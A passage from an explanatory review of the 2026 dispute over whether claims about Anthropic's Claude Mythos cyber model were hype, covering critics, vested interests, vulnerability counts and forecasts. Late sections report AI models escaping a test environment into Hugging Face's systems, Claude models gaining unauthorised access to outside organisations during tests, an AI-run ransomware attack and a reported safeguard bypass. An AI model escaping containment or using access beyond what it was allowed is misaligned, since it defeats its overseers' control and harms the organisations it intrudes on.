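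On June 10, CISA changed how US federal agencies decide which flaws to fix first. Its directive, Cornelißen explains, tells them to set patching deadlines according to whether the affected system is reachable from the internet, whether attackers are already exploiting the flaw, whether they can fully automate the attack, and whether it would give them partial or full control. In the worst cases, an agency has three days to fix the flaw and must also check whether anyone has already broken in.

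## The arguments that the claims are hype, and the replies

Most of the arguments in this dispute appeared within two weeks of the Mythos Preview announcement on April 7, 2026, when outsiders could check very little. Eight months later, there is enough evidence to see how they have held up. But counts of bugs or attacks can't settle some of the disagreement, such as how far to trust a company that calls its own product dangerous.

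### Who profits from alarm

Bruce Schneier, the security writer, called the announcement "very much a PR play by Anthropic" on April 13, in *On Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing* (2026). He added that it had worked, because reporters repeated the company's talking points uncritically. In June the AI critic Gary Marcus described a routine of "scare, hype, release" in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, comparing the announcement to OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 in 2019. OpenAI said that model was too dangerous to release, but later released it. Several people behind that decision, including Dario Amodei, now run Anthropic.

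That sequence fits sincere caution equally well, since a worried company would also hold a model back, add safeguards and then release it. Marcus also wrote that anyone could now use Mythos for the right price, which is not quite accurate. According to Techdirt, Anthropic kept Mythos 5 for vetted companies and gave the public Fable 5, which passes suspicious requests to a weaker model.

The usual reply to the argument from motive is that holding a model back costs money. 80,000 Hours' *How scary is Claude Mythos?* (2026) points out that Anthropic's annualised revenue had grown from $9 billion to $30 billion in three months, and suggests that releasing Mythos could have pushed it into the hundreds of billions, though that figure is speculative. If the model was not ready for general sale, or Anthropic lacked the computers to run it for everyone, a two-month delay cost the company little and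 brought it publicity. Outsiders don't have the figures to decide between these accounts.

The events of June are better evidence that alarm about a model can hurt its developer. Days after Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the US government imposed export controls on both, and Anthropic shut off access until the end of the month. According to Techdirt, the government acted because Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors, had alerted it to a way around the safeguards.

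Much of the sceptics' best evidence also came from Anthropic. The day after the announcement, Marcus objected in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown* that the company had tested the model against a target whose sandbox was turned off. But Anthropic had itself disclosed both this and several flaws that the model had failed to exploit, facts that a company interested only in causing alarm would have left out.

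Other parties to the dispute have interests too. In Semgrep's *Mythos*, the company's founder considers the model a significant advance and expects that companies will need to spend more on application security, which Semgrep sells. In July, SC Media's *Why Mythos is the cybersecurity crisis we need* (2026) advertised a webcast on how to use Mythos "to justify long-postponed security upgrades". Its sponsor was Tanium, which sells software for managing and patching computers.

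| Who | Verdict that suits them | How they gain |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI and Google | The newest models are a big advance | They sell the models |
| Security vendors such as Tanium and Semgrep | The danger is urgent | Customers spend more on security |
| AISLE | The harness matters more than the model | It sells a system that can use many models |
| Consultants such as TrustedSec | Basic defences matter most | Clients pay for help with them |
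| Data companies such as VulnCheck | Few of the many flaws matter | Customers pay to learn which ones |
| Critics such as Marcus | The claims are hype | They attract readers |

Almost everyone who knows enough to judge the claims has a stake in one of these conclusions, so ignoring interested parties would leave very few sources. It makes more sense to look for statements that go against the source's interest, such as a software maker's admission that its product had hundreds of serious flaws.

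### Claims that outsiders could not check

Schneier and David Lie made a more careful argument on April 17, in Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity*. They accepted that holding the model back was "evidence of seriousness", but wrote that the public had seen only "a highlight reel of spectacular successes". Anthropic had not revealed how often Mythos flagged harmless code as vulnerable. Without that rate, readers could not tell whether the model worked almost alone or needed skilled people to discard thousands of false alarms. Schneier and Lie asked for independent audits, mandatory publication of overall performance figures, and funded access for researchers.

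*Anthropic, Mythos, and the Dark Reality No One Is Talking About* (Jericho, 2026) had attacked the severity claims two days earlier. Jericho, who has long experience with vulnerability databases, objected that Anthropic had extrapolated from 198 reviews to thousands of flaws. The company had also not named the scoring system behind its ratings, which matters because the same flaw can be medium under one version of the standard system and critical under another.

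Cal Newport, a computer scientist and author, went furthest. In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, also from April, he advised readers to "almost entirely discount" AI companies' claims until someone had verified them independently.

The reply is that people can check claims about secret bugs as the details come out. The doubters were right about severity, because later reviews upheld fewer of the model's high and critical ratings than the April figures had suggested. Anthropic's claims that the bugs existed have held up much better, and outside firms have confirmed thousands of them. The false alarm rate that Schneier and Lie wanted is still unknown, because those firms did not review a random sample.

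Newport's rule was therefore too strict. Readers had reason to doubt such claims heavily, but not to dismiss them almost entirely. A reader who followed the rule in April would have dismissed a claim that Mozilla's engineers soon supported with 271 fixes.

The three checks Newport cited were also all based on one experiment, by Stanislav Fort of AISLE, in which the models were given the faulty code. Newport cited the experiment itself, a post by the chief executive of the AI company Hugging Face, and a verdict from Schneier. A reader commented under the article that the post described Fort's experiment, and Schneier had also relied on the experiment.

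People can also misread the data when more of it is published. Schneier and Lie wrote that Mythos had turned its Firefox bugs into 181 usable attacks. But 181 was the number of successful attempts, nearly all of which used the same two bugs, as Anthropic had explained in its system card.

### Old abilities and old kinds of error

Newport also argued that Mythos could do nothing new. He cited a 2024 experiment in which GPT-4 exploited 87% of the known vulnerabilities it was given. He also cited Anthropic's claim in February that Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 previously unknown ones. He called Mythos's gain of about 16 points over Opus 4.6 on CyberGym "solid incremental progress". Point Estimate's *How good is Mythos?* said that GPT-5.5 was only slightly behind, at 81.8%, and that Mythos Preview was almost exactly on the existing trend.

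Both arguments rely on a test where scores were nearing the maximum, and even there the gain halved the failure rate. Epoch AI's index, which includes newer exploit benchmarks, put Mythos Preview well ahead of the trend. Epoch AI could not tell how large the advance in finding flaws was, because Project Glasswing had also greatly increased spending on the search. Newport was right that the ability to find flaws was not new, but the exploit results contradict his suggestion that Mythos might be little more than Opus 4.6 tuned for a few benchmarks.

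Another version of the argument is that the flaws themselves are not novel. Mozilla saw no bug that an elite human researcher could not have found, and most of the year's publicised discoveries were familiar types, such as memory errors. But an attacker does not need a new type of flaw. The FreeBSD overflow was a textbook error, and it still gave full control of a server to anyone who could reach it. According to Jericho, more than 40% of vulnerabilities disclosed in 2025 were web flaws of types that people generally find easily, which suggests that programmers keep repeating well-known mistakes.

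The lack of new types of flaw is better used as an argument for optimism. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, described two possible futures in Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. In the first, the models are just past human ability and there is "a huge but finite pool of flaws" to fix. In the second, every new model uncovers types of flaw that nobody had imagined. The discoveries so far fit the first future better, though models that learned from past bug reports may be slow to recognise flaws unlike those in the reports.

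### How much of the work people did

Headlines usually credit a model with discoveries that also depended on people, who chose the software, built the harness and checked the results. Several speakers made this point at a July 30 forum held by the CVE Program (2026). Deana O'Meara of Nvidia said results depend heavily on the harness, context and workflow around the model. Ken Williams of Broadcom said the quality of findings varies widely for the same reason, and that not every researcher can afford the strongest models.

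Counts of fixes may slightly overstate how many real bugs the models find. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reports that Madison Ficorilli of GitHub told a conference in August that AI-written reports had become mostly valid, which made the wrong ones harder to spot. Checking a convincing report can take so long that people sometimes just fix whatever it describes, and the fix can then be mistaken for confirmation even when there was no bug.

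The best reply comes from cases where the people and the harness stayed the same. Mozilla's engineers needed only to swap in the new model, and ExploitBench ran all nine models in the same harness. Schneier called the announcement a PR play, but he wrote in the same post that the new models could do more from a single prompt without an elaborate set-up. People still do much of the checking, but their share of the work is shrinking. At the CVE forum, Chris Nims of Capital One said that about 80% of the AI-generated fixes he was discussing had needed no changes, although people reviewed them all.

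A model that needs a lot of human help could still be useful to attackers. Schneier and Lie expected Mythos to be weakest on software unlike its training data, such as industrial control systems and medical devices. An attacker who knows one of these fields could supply the missing expertise and use the model to do the rest. The need for experts limits how many people can carry out such an attack, but it is less of an obstacle for criminals and governments that already employ them.

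### Whether more bugs mean more harm

Justin Elze (2026), of the security consultancy TrustedSec, wrote in *Mythos, Memory Loss, and the Part InfoSec Keeps Missing* on April 17 that "the capability shift is real" but "the hype is still wrong". He argued that most organisations are breached through phishing, stolen passwords, exposed equipment and flaws they already knew about. An attacker who can buy a password does not need a new memory error, so a flaw matters only if attackers can reach it at a cost they are willing to pay.

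Elze also expects software and business practices to adapt, as they have before. Criminals once stole card numbers in bulk from the tills of large American retailers, but this became less profitable after chip cards and better encryption made the stolen data less useful. In *Before Mythos There Was SATAN*, Maier (2026) recounts a scare from 1995, when the press treated the release of SATAN, a free network scanner, as the end of the online world. That comparison is weaker because SATAN listed known weaknesses, while Mythos finds unknown ones and writes exploits for them.

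Elze himself gives much of the reply. If a model can quickly turn a patch into an exploit, slow updates become more dangerous, and they were already one of the most common problems. The harm would come through ordinary attacks on known flaws, which Google and VulnCheck have since found attackers exploiting faster.

Aspen Digital's August review, *beyond model restrictions* (2026), lists more dramatic cases. Besides the zero-day exploit that Google attributed to AI in May, it describes what the security company Sysdig considers the first documented ransomware attack run entirely by an AI agent, which rewrote its own exploit code in 31 seconds. In July, OpenAI's models escaped from a test based on ExploitGym and spent about two and a half days inside Hugging Face's systems. These cases show that AI agents can carry out real intrusions, but they are still few, and the OpenAI case was an accident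 during the developer's own testing.

Aspen Digital also puts the average time between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation at under one day, a figure from Zero Day Clock. Jericho had already questioned that site's methods in April, and VulnCheck's median for the first half of the year was 80 days. The shorter figure is not a reliable guide to how soon a typical flaw is exploited.

Shubham Shah, who leads a research team at the security company Searchlight Cyber, made the newest version of the harm argument on December 2. In *can we stop with the vulnerability fear, uncertainty and doubt, please* (Shah, 2026), he wrote that the autumn's famous flaws in PHP, the web server nginx and Java were largely impractical for mass attacks. He fears that repeated alarms will leave defenders too tired to react to a flaw that is easy to exploit everywhere, as Log4Shell was in 2021. He wants researchers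 to ask how likely mass exploitation is, and how easily an attacker could achieve it, before they call a flaw an emergency.

Those are good questions, but they are hard to answer in advance. Attackers tried to exploit the PHP flaws before the patches came out, and many site owners took their servers offline. If few sites were then compromised, the flaws may have been impractical to exploit, or the emergency response may have worked. Shah's account of the Java flaw also shows a drawback of judging flaws by impact alone. His team found it by September 22, about eight weeks before it made the news. They did not report it to Oracle, which maintains Java, because it affected few types of processor and was awkward to exploit, a decision Shah now regrets.

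### "Vulnpocalypse" and its rivals

By November 18, Hendrix and Faler had collected 25 names for the flood of AI-found flaws, eight of them ending in "-pocalypse". The best known is "vulnpocalypse", which Anthropic did not coin. Rich Mogull of the Cloud Security Alliance wrote on April 8 that security insiders had already been using it for months. *The Wall Street Journal* used "Bugmageddon" the following week, and J.P. Morgan strategist Michael Cembalest added "Patchmageddon" in July.

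In a talk at the July forum called "The Vulnpocalypse is Cancelled", Jerry Gamblin of Empirical Security argued that the CVE catalogue exists to give flaws names, that part of its growth comes from better reporting, and that words like "apocalypse" and "tsunami" push managers into unproductive responses. Lindsey Cerkovnik, then a branch chief at the US cybersecurity agency CISA, recalled in August that a presenter at a CVE listening session had wanted to "kill the word". She sympathised because she thought people find it harder to act on a threat when it has a silly name that makes it sound unsolvable.

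She also recalled product-security teams making the opposite complaint, that they felt "inundated" with reports. Katie Noble of Intel, who sits on the CVE Program's board, doubted that the programme could keep up.

Much of this disagreement comes from using one word for both the workload of the people who fix flaws and the number of successful attacks. The workload has certainly exploded, but the evidence for a matching explosion in attacks is much weaker. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre avoided this confusion in May, when it told organisations to prepare for a "vulnerability patch wave". Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy security chief, confused the two in November when, according to a newspaper report that Hendrix and Faler cite, he warned of a "vulnerability tsunami" within months that would leave too little time to patch critical infrastructure.

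### Who changed their minds

Two of Schneier's comments can look like a reversal. In an April interview, *Claude Mythos Is Mostly “Marketing Hype”*, he said the evidence so far suggested Mythos might not be a step change. On November 2, in *AI Vulnerability Finding* (2026), he quoted an astonished comment about the number of critical bugs found in the previous month and replied, "It is a new world out there."

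But he had never denied that the change was coming. On April 13 he wrote that the people panicking were "correct about the problem" and that only the timing was uncertain. In his November post he no longer treats the timing as uncertain, but he doesn't credit Mythos. He could consistently hold both that Anthropic oversold one model and that AI has transformed the field.

Shah admitted a mistake about how people would react, not about the models. In August he had expected AI-found flaws to cause alarm only when they led to mass attacks, and he now calls that naive. Stenberg has enrolled curl in Anthropic's scanner programme but has not withdrawn his verdict on Mythos. Marcus claimed vindication in June because the world had not ended.

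### The forecasts of April and May

Forecasts of AI capabilities have mostly come true, some of them early, but forecasts of the resulting harm have been less accurate or are still unresolved.

- Stamos said in April that open-weight models would catch up at finding bugs in about six months, after which every ransomware group could find and exploit flaws cheaply. The first part was close, judging by Epoch AI's October estimate, though that covers cyber skills in general. The second part remains unproven.
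- Embrace The Red's *Given Enough Agents, All Bugs Become Shallow* allowed six to twelve months for comparable open-weight models, and the early end of that range was about right. The policy writer Dean Ball, whom *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* quotes, expected other countries to have similar models "within a year or two". China needed about six months.
- Jericho treated a doubling of disclosures in 2026 as a "conservative estimate". The CVE catalogue had doubled its 2025 total by mid-November. Jericho also predicted that even a 25% increase would harm organisations as much as it helped them, but nobody has measured the two sides of that comparison.
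- Schneier predicted that defenders would lose the advantage they had while models were better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. That advantage has shrunk a great deal, now that even open-weight models can write working exploits.
- Marcus advised on April 8 that there was "no need to panic just yet". No catastrophe has followed, so the advice has held up. His claim that the model was only incrementally better has not held up for exploits.
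- Schneier and Lie expected Mythos to struggle with specialised software. Google has since reported that Gemini 4 Argon found a critical flaw in software that hospitals use worldwide. That is one success by a later model, and the forecast still needs a proper test.
- 80,000 Hours thought that Mythos could probably break out of any software "box" if it had useful tools. OpenAI's models did escape from a test in July, and Anthropic later found three cases, the earliest from April, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations during tests. Containment can clearly fail, but these cases do not show that it always would.
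- The National Cyber Security Centre's patch wave arrived on schedule, with a record release from Microsoft in July and 1,000 extra contractors at Bank of America.
- Anthropic's projection in May of nearly 3,900 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities among its existing candidates is still unconfirmed.
- Anthropic's researchers predicted in April that attackers might gain more at first and defenders more in the long run. Attackers have become faster, but it is too early to judge the long run.
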